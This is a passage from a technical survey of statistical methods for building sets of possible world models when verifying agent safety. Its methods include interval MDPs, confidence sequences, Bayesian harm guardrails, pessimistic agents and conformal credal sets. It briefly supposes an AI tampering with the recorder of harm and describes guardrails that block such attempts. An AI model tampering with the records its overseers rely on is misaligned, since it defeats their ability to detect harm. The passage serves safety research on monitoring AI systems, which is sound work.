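### The cost of dividing the error rate

An MDP with 1,000 transitions leaves each interval only 0.005% of error probability when δ is 5%. For a state and action with the robot's counts, the upper bound on a collision then rises as follows:

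| Intervals that share δ = 5% | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (collisions only) | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| 3 (all outcomes of one move) | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 16.8% | 6.4% |

Dividing δ by a thousand raises the Hoeffding half-width only from 0.096 to 0.163, because the half-width depends on the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ. The Clopper–Pearson bound more than doubles but remains far lower.

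Having little data for each state and action usually widens the intervals more than dividing δ among them does. Separating the 20 wet-floor moves from the 180 dry-floor moves, which include the collision, gives six transitions. With δ divided equally, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the collision probability is 4.2% on dry floors and 24% on wet ones. Assigning the whole 5% to the wet-floor collision interval would only lower its upper bound to 17%.

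The shares of δ can differ, as long as their sum is at most δ. A builder could give most of the error probability to the transitions that lead to harm and accept wide intervals for the rest. The builder must fix the shares before anyone opens the log, for the same reason that the IDM's strength must be fixed by then.

### Rectangular sets

An interval MDP is rectangular, meaning its set of admissible models is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action. Researchers describe the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the worst admissible distribution for that state and action, regardless of its picks for other states and actions.

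Robust value iteration works because this independence lets the verifier solve a small problem for each state and action instead of one large problem for the whole model. Suilen and colleagues report that computing a policy's worst-case value takes polynomial time when the set is rectangular and convex but is NP-hard in general without rectangularity, so no efficient method is likely to exist for every case. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) also presents rectangularity as the assumption that lets classical algorithms carry over to the robust setting, and surveys several special classes of non-rectangular sets.

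Because these sets are rectangular, the verifier also doesn't need to know whether the collision rate is fixed or varies from move to move. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Garud Iyengar that both assumptions give the same worst-case value when the agent and nature each choose based only on the current state.

The disadvantage is that nature may combine values that could never occur together. Suppose a misaligned camera makes collisions more likely on turns to one side and less likely on turns to the other. Engineers know that the collision rates on left and right turns add up to 2%, but not how they divide. A route with one turn each way then has a collision probability of about 2%, however the total is divided. If the set bounds each rate separately, each can be anywhere from 0 to 2%, so nature sets both to 2% and the verifier reports almost 4%.

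A partial remedy is to require nature to choose for all actions in a state together, without seeing which one the agent will take. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown probability. The agent's guaranteed reward is 55 if nature sees the action first and 75 if it does not. This doesn't help with the camera, because the two turns happen in different states.

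### Using shared parameters to tighten the set

Schnitzer and colleagues narrow the set by writing the transition probabilities as known formulas with a few unknown parameters. In their example, a rover on Mars communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the position and the unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are the same everywhere.

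The method starts with the usual counts and intervals. If two transitions have the same formula, it pools their counts and gives them one interval, so δ is divided among fewer intervals. Each interval from l to u becomes a constraint on the parameters, l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u. The parameter values that satisfy every constraint form a region that contains the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraints add no further error probability, because the true values satisfy all of them whenever the intervals contain the true transition probabilities.

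In the camera example, suppose the log has many left turns, so their collision rate is estimated at between 0.8% and 1.2%, but so few right turns that their rate could be anywhere up to 10%. With separate intervals, the worst case for the route is about 11%. Since the two rates add up to 2%, the right-turn rate must also lie between 0.8% and 1.2%, which reduces the worst case to 2.4%. A formula can tighten the interval even for a transition that the log doesn't contain.

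The remaining gap between 2.4% and the true 2% comes from rectangularity. Finding the exact worst case over the parameter region is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the region in ways that make it rectangular again. Their tightest version allows a different point in the parameter region for each state and action. An intermediate version uses the smallest and largest values of each formula over the region as a new interval. The loosest keeps only a separate range for each parameter. All three contain the exact set, so they keep its coverage.

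They tested the methods on six benchmark families, with 100,000 simulated runs in each case and a confidence of 99.9%. The verifier computed the worst and best values each set allowed for the policy that is optimal in the true model. The baseline already pooled the counts of transitions with identical formulas.

| Benchmark | Baseline intervals | Intermediate method |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, smallest version (probability of success) | 0.670–0.814 | 0.719–0.767 |
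| Mars rover, smallest version (probability of success) | 0–0.797 | 0.488–0.515 |
| Parallel betting, middle version (expected total) | 26.4–40.6 | 31.1–32.9 |
| Glider, largest version (expected total) | 66.4–35,254 | 75.6–76.0 |

The method matters in practice because the baseline gives the rover a lower bound of zero, which guarantees nothing. The tightest method narrowed the aircraft range a little further, to 0.725–0.761, but took 47 seconds instead of about 6, and on the rover it exceeded the two-hour limit. The intermediate method also ran out of time on the largest parallel betting model, which has 185,209 different formulas. Separate parameter ranges narrowed that model's interval from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7, but on another benchmark they gave a much wider interval than the baseline, 16.6–5,422 instead of 38.4–49.3.

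These gains depend on the formulas being right. If they are, the constraints contradict one another with probability at most δ, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the model. For example, if the log showed a left-turn collision rate between 3% and 4%, no right-turn rate could bring the total to 2%. The builder could then fall back on the original intervals, which are never empty, but these are wrong too if the mistake was to pool two transitions that really differ. When data are scarce, the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with many wrong formulas, so the region will not be empty. A builder should therefore have physical or design reasons for each shared parameter, in addition to a nonempty region.

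### What the builder must know beforehand

The error rate δ accounts only for sampling error. The construction assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects the next one. If the robot's braking depends on its battery level and the state omits the battery level, the moves aren't independent draws from one distribution, and the stated coverage may not hold.

Some guarantees also require a list of the possible next states. Suppose an operator wants to bound the probability that a robot ever drives off a loading dock, with no limit on its working life. That probability is 0 if the chance of a fall is zero on every move, but 1 if the chance is one in a billion on every move, because the robot will eventually fall. No finite log is enough to distinguish these cases. Kueffner and colleagues therefore point out that PAC guarantees for reaching a state over an unlimited horizon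 are impossible in general unless the builder knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

If every possible transition has probability at least p_min, the builder can eventually rule out a transition that never appears. The chance of missing a possible transition in n visits is at most (1 − p_min)^n. If p_min is 0.1%, the agent must try the action 2,995 times in that state before this chance falls below 5%. After 200 visits, the builder could rule out an unseen transition at the same 5% level only if p_min were about 1.5% or more. This step also uses up part of δ, because the builder might wrongly discard a transition that exists.

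A list of successors makes the statistics easier, but compiling it often takes judgment. In a board game or a communication protocol, the rules determine the list. In a warehouse, engineers have to think of every way a move could end, and δ doesn't include the probability that they forget one. A verifier can still bound the effect of an unlisted outcome over a fixed number of moves, but the bound grows with that number.

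### Data gathered while the agent adapts

A Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding interval is valid when the number of observations is fixed in advance, but operators often log some moves, compute the bound, and log more if the bound is too high.

Suppose a robot's true collision rate is 1%, and the operator keeps logging moves until the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound drops below 1%. This happens after 299 moves with no collision, 473 with one or 628 with two. The probability that the operator has stopped is 5.0% by move 299, 7.6% by move 473 and 9.3% by move 628, and it keeps rising as logging continues. Whenever the operator stops, the bound is wrong because it is below the true rate.

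Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson's, and any small enough error rate, some transition probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval at some point if sampling never stops. They found that most published methods for verifying MDPs by repeated sampling reuse the full error rate δ at every check, which invalidates the methods' proofs of correctness.

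The same problem arises when the agent uses its past results to choose its actions, because the number of visits to each state then depends on the data. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by treating the outcomes for each state and action as an endless list drawn in advance, with each visit revealing the next entry. The agent's choices affect when it reads an entry but not what the entry contains, so an interval that is valid for every possible number of entries is valid however the agent behaves. The paper obtains such an interval by dividing δ among all the possible visit counts. For the robot's three outcomes and up to 200 visits, this raises Weissman's upper bound on the probability of a collision from 11.4% to 16.4%.

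Dividing δ in this way is wasteful, because the bound after 200 moves uses nearly the same data as the bound after 199. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals valid at every sample size simultaneously, can take this overlap into account. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a version of Weissman's inequality with this property, whose radius after n observations is √((2/n)(1 + 1/n)·ln(√(n+1)·(2^K − 2)/δ)). For the robot this gives an upper bound of 14.2%, and the operator may stop at any point.

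Kueffner and colleagues obtain tighter confidence sequences from a test that works like a bet. A hypothetical gambler tests a candidate collision rate q by starting with one dollar and betting on each move at odds that would be fair if q were the true rate. After each move, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the outcome's probability under a forecast based on earlier moves, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true rate, the expected wealth stays at one dollar, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching 1/δ dollars to δ. With δ at 5%, the builder therefore discards every q for which the gambler's wealth has reached 20 dollars and keeps the rest.

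If the forecasts start from a uniform prior, the wealth after one collision in 200 moves is 1/(40,200·q·(1 − q)^199). It reaches 20 at a collision rate of about 5.2%, which becomes the upper bound. This is nearly twice the Clopper–Pearson bound of 2.8%, but remains valid if the operator decides to continue. This prior has a different role from those in the IDM. A poor choice widens the set, because the gambler wins less against false rates, but it cannot reduce the coverage below 1 − δ.

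In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods for verifying MDPs while collecting data. They repeated each experiment ten times and scored each method by the average ratio of the samples it needed to those the best method needed for the same model. Their most efficient method scored 1.3. It applies the betting test to the whole distribution over next states and bounds the value directly, without an interval for each transition. The betting test with a uniform prior scored 1.5. An improved version of a 2019 method, the only other sound method they knew of, scored 50.

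Better intervals explain only part of this gap. The new methods update the worst-case values after every sample and use them to decide where to sample next. The 2019 method also collects much larger batches before it computes anything, which wastes samples on easy models. With smaller batches, Clopper–Pearson intervals and a different schedule for dividing δ, the older approach of alternating between sampling and solving scored 5.9. The statistical method still matters a great deal, and an operator who pays for every robot trial should prefer a betting test to repeated Hoeffding intervals.

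### When the environment varies

All these methods assume there is one true MDP. A manufacturer who sells the same robot to many warehouses has a different problem, because floors, layouts and traffic vary from site to site. Collecting more data at one warehouse would narrow the set of models for that warehouse, but the manufacturer would learn nothing about the next customer's warehouse.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) give a guarantee at two levels. They assume that environments are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. They train a policy on one group of sampled environments and verify it on a separate group. For each environment in the verification group, they build an interval MDP from simulated runs and compute the policy's worst-case performance. The lowest of these results is the performance guarantee.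 They then use scenario optimisation to bound the risk, which is the probability that the policy performs below this guarantee in a new environment.

Only the verification intervals need guaranteed coverage, so the method can use narrower intervals for training, such as linearly updating intervals, which have no stated error rate.

If a policy's performance in 300 verification environments were known exactly, the bound on the risk would be about 1.5% at 99% confidence, since (1 − 0.015)^300 is about 1%. But each interval MDP has its own chance of missing the true model, which Schnitzer and colleagues set to 1 in 10,000. The probability that all 300 are right is then 97%, less than the 99% they want. They therefore allow a few of the interval MDPs to be wrong and treat those environments as if the policy had failed in them, which raises the bound on the risk to 2.7%.

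In their drone benchmark, the method guaranteed that the policy would reach its target without hitting an obstacle with probability at least 71.0%, and the policy achieved at least 71.1% in every verification environment. The measured risk was 0.3%, below the bound of 2.7%. A user who wants a higher performance guarantee can discard the worst environments and accept more risk. Discarding five raised the bound on the drone's risk to 5.2%, and discarding ten raised it to 7.5%.

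If the performance guarantee limits harm to ε, the bound on total harm for a robot in a new warehouse is roughly ε + 2.7% + 1%, where the 1% is the chance that the risk bound is wrong. When ε is small, the total depends mostly on how many warehouses the manufacturer has sampled, and more moves in the same warehouses would hardly reduce it. The bound also requires the 300 sites to be independent draws from the same population as future customers' sites, so 300 days in one warehouse would not be enough.

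## Keeping the hypotheses that a Bayesian posterior still finds plausible

Confidence intervals for transitions require a list of states and repeated visits to each. If the warehouse robot meets a new kind of forklift, there are no counts for that situation, and logging more moves among the old forklifts won't supply them. The builder can instead write down whole theories of the environment. Each theory assigns probabilities to what will follow any history of actions and observations, even in situations that have never occurred. The builder gives every theory a prior weight, updates the weights on the data by Bayes' rule and keeps the theories whose weight passes a threshold, and the verifier then guards against the worst of those.

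Dalrymple and colleagues left the choice of threshold open. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the probability of harm may be too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the true probability.

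### Independent data

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the builder has a finite or countable list of distinct theories. If the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero, its posterior weight tends to 1 as data accumulate.

Let P(τ|D) be the posterior weight of theory τ after data D, and let h(τ) be the probability of harm that τ assigns to the proposed action. The guardrail uses the theory with the largest product P(τ|D)·h(τ), which favors theories that are plausible and assign harm a high probability. Once the true theory has the largest weight on the list, the guardrail can't underestimate the harm, because any theory with a larger product must assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does.

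The theorem guarantees that this happens after some finite number of observations, but it gives no way to calculate that number.

### Dependent data and the retained set

An agent that learns as it acts doesn't produce independent data, because each result affects what it does next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues define a theory as a distribution over the entire sequence of observations. The posterior weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the sequence runs. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as does the betting test for collision rates. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

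To construct the retained set, the builder ranks the theories by posterior weight, w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ …, and chooses a threshold α between 0 and 1. The nth theory stays in the set if

w_n ≥ α·(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

Each theory must therefore hold at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. The set is always finite, even when the list of theories is not. The guarantee requires

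α < δ · (prior weight of the true theory).

Under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the retained set at every step, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest value in the set. This holds because the true theory's weight probably stays above α, and any theory with a weight of at least α passes the test, since the sum in parentheses can't exceed 1. The δ here is a coverage error rate, even though the method starts from a prior.

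The limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall is tight. In an example by Bengio and colleagues, the true theory gives the first observation probability δ, a rival theory gives it probability 1, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to nearly δ times its prior value when that value is small, and no later data can restore it.

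### Four theories of the robot's collision rate

Suppose the builder considers four theories, in which the robot collides on 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% or 10% of its moves, and gives each a prior weight of 25%. If a log of 200 moves contains one collision, its likelihood under a theory with collision rate p is proportional to p(1 − p)^199. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all four gives the posterior weights.

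| Collision rate | Posterior weight | Share of the weight down to this rank | Kept at α = 20% | Kept at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61.0% | 100% | yes | yes |
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 30.8% | yes | yes |
| 2% | 11.9% | 11.9% | no | yes |
| 10% | 0.0000026% | 0.0000026% | no | no |

At α = 20%, the robot's collision rate under the worst retained theory is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%. At α = 1%, that rate is 2% and the robot fails. Only the second result has a useful guarantee. If the true theory has a prior weight of 25%, the guarantee holds for any error rate δ above 4% at α = 1%, but only for error rates above 80% at α = 20%.

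The actual risk of error is lower in this example. If the true rate were 2%, the higher threshold would exclude the true theory in about 9% of 200-move logs. The theorem's bound is higher because it covers logs of every length and every way the data might depend on one another.

The rule for independent data would also approve the robot. The product of weight and collision rate is largest for the 0.5% theory, so the guardrail would use that theory even if the true rate were 2%. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for dependent data that needs no retained set. It divides the largest such product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. At δ = 5%, this bounds the collision probability at 24%, whereas the retained set gives a bound of 2%.

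Averaging over the theories gives a collision probability of 0.57%, which would meet the limit too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such an average for a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, because averaging avoids committing to one interpretation of the evidence. But an average can hide a plausible theory under which the action is dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a later version of the guardrail on the posterior and states that the guardrail's safety is relative to that posterior, which can be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data.

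### How the prior weight of the true theory enters

With four equal priors, the true theory has a prior weight of 25% whichever one it is. If the priors are unequal, the builder doesn't know that weight, because they don't know which theory is true, so α has to suit the smallest weight that the true theory might have.

Suppose the builder thinks a 2% collision rate is unlikely and gives that theory a prior weight of 1% and each of the others 33%. After the same log, its posterior weight is 0.41%, so a threshold of 1% excludes it. To keep the error rate to 5%, the threshold would have to be below 0.05%, and the theory would stay in the set.

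Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid this problem by keeping every hypothesis whose prior weight divided by its posterior weight is below 1/δ. The true hypothesis then stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and nobody needs to know its prior weight. At δ = 5%, a theory is excluded once its weight falls to a twentieth of its prior value or less. The unlikely 2% theory has fallen only from 1% to 0.41%, so it stays. As in the betting test, a poor prior widens the set without reducing its coverage. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Robbins and Siegmund.

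For whole theories of the world, however, this rule can make the set too wide to be useful. Suppose a theory agrees with the true one up to today but predicts a collision on every move from tomorrow on. Its weight relative to its prior has changed by the same factor as the true theory's, so the rule keeps both, however small the false theory's prior weight. The upper probability of a collision tomorrow is then 100%. A fixed threshold α can exclude such a theory because its absolute weight is small. Bengio and colleagues' rule therefore relies on the prior to exclude far-fetched untested possibilities, and the builder has to defend that choice of prior. They list as an open problem that simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

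### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each of the ten arms had ten known features, each present or absent. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all had equal priors. The agent tended to choose arms with higher expected rewards, but a reward above a certain level made the bandit explode and ended the episode. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every arm.

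Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrail rejected few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. When α was near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the retained set with a low α, although the experiment violated the rule's assumptions.

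Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% probability of harm. If every action carried that much risk, the agent would die in about 93% of 25-step episodes. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the acceptable risk over the system's lifetime.

In a separate test of tightness, the agent chose arms at random and the guardrail didn't intervene. The theorem guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm in a fraction 1 − α/P of cases, where P is the prior weight of the true theory. With 1,024 equal priors, this fraction is negative for any α above about 0.1%, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. For larger α, the measured fraction was well above the guaranteed one. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated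 the harm. It did well overall because of its estimates for less dangerous actions, so an auditor should check the dangerous ones separately.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already described an agent built on a similar rule. The agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over those models. A larger β makes the set larger and the agent more pessimistic. In the robot example, β = 80% keeps the 0.5% and 0.1% theories, and β = 95% adds the 2% theory.

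The two rules can differ greatly when many theories are equally plausible. If 1,000 theories have equal posterior weights, a β of 95% keeps 951 of them, while Bengio and colleagues' rule with α = 5% keeps only 20, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. If the prior weights were equal too, their guarantee would require α to be below 0.005% for an error rate of 5%, and with α that small the rule would keep all 1,000.

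Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a trusted human, choose the action. It does so when it finds the mentor might earn much more reward, or when its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened and that is simple enough to compute. Consider a variant of the true model in which all rewards stop forever once E happens. As long as E hasn't happened, the variant predicts the data exactly as well as the true model, so it keeps its share of the weight. If it is in the agent's set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes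 E for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of the variant).

For a variant with a prior weight of one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in 20 million. The theorem applies to harms that nobody has specified, but only because the agent keeps doomsday theories, which can also make a set too wide. The mentor can keep these theories from paralysing the agent.

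### If the true theory is not on the list

All these results assume that the true theory has positive prior weight (realizability). Suppose the robot's true collision rate is 4%, which matches none of the four theories. After 200 moves with eight collisions, the 10% theory still has about 3% of the weight. A threshold of 1% keeps it, so the upper bound covers the true rate. After 10,000 moves, the posterior will almost certainly be concentrated on the 2% theory. By relative entropy, the measure that governs Bayesian updating, the 10% theory is about three times as far from the truth as the 2% theory. The extra data will have lowered the upper bound to 2%, half the true rate.

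The posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and two theories, one in which the coin is biased toward heads and one in which it is equally biased toward tails. The posterior weights swing back and forth forever, and each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

For a single collision rate, the builder can fix the problem by admitting a continuous range of rates. For models of whole worlds, Cohen and Hutter propose a list large enough to make the assumption harmless, such as all computable probabilistic models, but nobody can calculate the posterior over such a list. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that any class containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than the agent. A longer list also leaves less prior weight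 for each theory, which requires a smaller α and so widens the retained set.

A list may also contain the true theory along with a rival that no correct record can refute. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means that harm occurred with one in which it means that the system recorded harm. The two agree as long as the recorder works, so their relative weights stay the same. With a small enough α, the set probably keeps both until the recorder first fails. If tampering with the recorder counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with it.

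### Hypotheses that constrain only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption by letting each hypothesis be a set of distributions. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a model assigns a convex set of distributions over observations to each action. A model counts as true if the environment's actual distribution lies in the set at every step, so several models can be true at once. The actual distribution can vary within the set in any way, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. In their example of a household robot, the model gives fixed probabilities for the robot's own movements but only a set of distributions for the behaviour of the people around it.

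For the warehouse robot, one such hypothesis could be that the collision rate always lies between 1% and 5%. This is true whether the rate stays at 4% or drifts within that range. But under this hypothesis, the probability of exactly one collision in 200 moves could be anything from about 0.04% to 27%, so there is no single likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. Appel and Kosoy replace the posterior with an estimator modelled on a prediction market.

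They prove bounds on regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the reward that the best policy could guarantee under a true model. For a robust MDP, in which each action in each state has a set of possible transition distributions, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match that rate is an open question. Kosoy (2024) had proved regret bounds for bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

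These theorems don't give a builder an admissible set with a known error rate for each action. A regret bound limits total losses over many episodes, so an agent can cause a serious accident while learning and still satisfy it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent for small problems in which the state doesn't change. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a bandit with a trap, but higher regret when the setting was relatively safe.

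Partial models are closer to the retained set. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen let each model abstain on questions outside its subject, so a weather model predicts only the weather. They report a proof that the combined predictions become accurate on the steps where an accurate partial model is active. They also give a bound on harm that holds with probability 1 − δ on those steps, but they have not yet proved that it approaches the true probability of harm. If the only accurate model of the robot covers only dry floors, the builder has no such bound for wet floors and must either forbid moves on them or find other evidence about those moves.

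## Using conformal prediction to build sets of distributions

A manufacturer may have a simulator that predicts how its robot will behave in a warehouse it has never visited. The simulator will have errors, and an admissible set based on it must allow for them. Conformal prediction measures those errors on held-back data and uses them to build a set with a stated coverage. It works with any predictor, and a poor one widens the set without lowering its coverage. The method assumes that the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but not that the model is correct. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

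### Split conformal prediction with 20 scores

Suppose the simulator predicts the robot's braking distance from its load, its speed and the floor. The operator uses some recorded stops to tune the simulator and holds back 20 others as calibration data. Each held-back stop gets a nonconformity score, a number that rises as the prediction fits worse. Here the score is the absolute error. In centimetres and in increasing order, the 20 scores are:

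0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 5.0

For m calibration scores and an error rate δ, the cutoff is the score in position

⌈(m + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With δ at 10%, this is ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, and the 19th score is 3.6 cm. For a new stop, the operator keeps every braking distance that would score at most 3.6 cm. If the simulator predicts 80 cm, the set runs from 76.4 to 83.6 cm.

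The formula uses m + 1 because the new stop also has a score. If the 21 stops are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks, so it is among the lowest 19 with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Without the correction, we would choose the 18th calibration score, because 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it, but the coverage would be only 18/21, or 85.7%.

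For δ = 5%, the cutoff is the largest score, 5.0 cm. For δ = 1%, the cutoff would be the 21st score, which does not exist, so the set has to include every possible braking distance. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration scores.

### The next outcome and the distribution of outcomes

The braking interval covers the next outcome, but a verifier who has to show that the robot collides in at most 1% of its moves needs a set that covers the outcome probabilities. These two kinds of coverage are easy to confuse.

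Suppose a completed move in the robot's log scores 0, a stall 1 and a collision 2. This scoring rule needs no tuning, so all 200 moves can be used for calibration. The conformal p-value of a candidate outcome is the share of the 201 scores (the 200 logged scores plus the candidate's own) that are at least as high as the candidate's. It is 100% for completion, 11/201 (5.5%) for a stall and 2/201 (0.995%) for a collision. The conformal set at error rate δ contains every outcome whose p-value exceeds δ. At 10% it contains only completion, and at 1% it contains completion and stalls but not collisions.

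The robot may exceed the 1% collision limit even when the 1% set leaves out collisions. Suppose its true collision rate is 2%. About 9% of its 200-move logs have at most one collision, and after any of these the set leaves out collisions. The set misses the next outcome only if such a log occurs and the next move is a collision, which has a probability of about 0.18%. This is well below 1%, so the conformal guarantee holds even though the robot breaks the limit.

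A verifier can still use outcome coverage by treating every outcome outside the set as a failure, but the error rate then applies to each move. At δ = 0.1%, which requires 999 calibration scores, the probability of a failure over 200 moves could reach 20%. If the set is instead built to contain the true distribution, δ applies only once for the whole sequence of moves.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution of outcomes. The paper derives outcome sets from given credal sets, whereas a verifier needs a way to obtain a valid credal set.

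### Calibrating on known distributions

The most direct way is to predict the distribution itself. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, assume calibration examples that pair each input with the true probabilities of its possible labels. The score is a distance between the predicted and true distributions, and the rest of the conformal procedure is unchanged. If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the resulting set contains the new case's true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ.

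For the robot, each example could be a whole warehouse. Suppose the manufacturer has logs from 20 sites, each long enough that the observed frequencies practically equal the true probabilities. The simulator predicts the three probabilities for each site, and the score is the total variation distance between the predicted and observed distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the scores are the same 20 numbers as before, now in percentage points, the cutoff at δ = 10% is again 3.6. At a new site where the simulator predicts collisions in 0.5% of moves, the set contains every distribution within 3.6 points of the prediction, so the upper probability of a collision is 4.1%.

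This set has the same shape as the ball from Weissman's inequality, but its radius depends on the simulator's errors at other sites, so the manufacturer needs no moves at the new one. However, an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 other sites with long logs.

The guarantee holds for any score, so the manufacturer can choose one that suits the specification. If only collisions matter, the score could be the true collision rate minus the predicted one. A site where the simulator misjudged only the stalls would then score zero, and adding the cutoff to the simulator's predicted collision rate would give an upper bound on the collision probability. As with the IDM's strength, the manufacturer has to choose the score before anyone sees the calibration scores.

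Javanmardi and colleagues tested their method on 3,113 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the shares of their answers served as the true distribution. The researchers used 500 pairs for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. They compared five scores, four of which measured how far the true distribution was from a single predicted one. The fifth used a predictor that returns a Dirichlet distribution over possible distributions. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target.

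To measure the size of a set, they laid a grid of 19,969 distributions over the three labels and calculated the share inside the set. They needed a grid because the method defines its sets only by the cutoff, with no explicit formula for their boundary. Such a grid becomes impractical with many classes. For a verifier, total variation is convenient because the set has flat sides and the worst case for the probability of an outcome lies at a corner. The software library *probly* (2026) also uses total variation in its implementation.

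### When calibration sites have short logs

True distributions are rarely available. A log of 200 moves gives only frequencies, and a conformal set calibrated on frequencies covers the frequencies that a similar log from the new site would show. Javanmardi and colleagues prove a correction for this. If replacing the true distribution with the observed frequencies changes a score by less than a tolerance c, except with probability η, the builder calibrates at the lower error rate (δ − η)/(1 − η) and adds c to the cutoff.

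The correction can make the set much larger. If each of the 20 sites has a log of 200 moves, Weissman's inequality gives a tolerance of 10.9 points at η = 5%. For an overall error rate of 10%, the builder has to calibrate at 5.3%, which makes the cutoff the largest score, 5.0 points. Adding the tolerance gives a radius of 15.9 points, and the upper probability of a collision rises from 4.1% to 16.4%. With 20,000 moves per site, the tolerance would fall to 1.1 points and the upper probability to 6.6%. Javanmardi and colleagues consider the choice of the tolerance and its probability an open problem in general, but suggest that classical statistics may provide both when the labels are frequencies.

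They also expect the correction to be unnecessary often, because noise usually increases the scores and so widens the set. In simulations with 3 to 10 classes, they replaced each true distribution with the frequencies in a sample of 1, 5, 10 or 100 draws. The sets reached their 90% target in almost every setting, even with a single draw, and narrowed as the number of draws increased.

This is not a guarantee, as the authors acknowledge, and it can fail badly for rare harms. Suppose every site has a true completion rate of 95%, but an overconfident simulator predicts 99.99% everywhere, and the manufacturer has one logged move from each of 20 sites. There is a 74% chance that at most one of these moves ends in a stall or collision. The 19th-smallest score is then only 0.01 points, because the simulator gave completion a 99.99% chance. The true distribution is about 5 points away from the prediction,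 so the set excludes it at every site. In the simulations, the predictor had learned the underlying probabilities from similar data, which made such overconfidence less likely.

### Conformal p-values as upper probabilities

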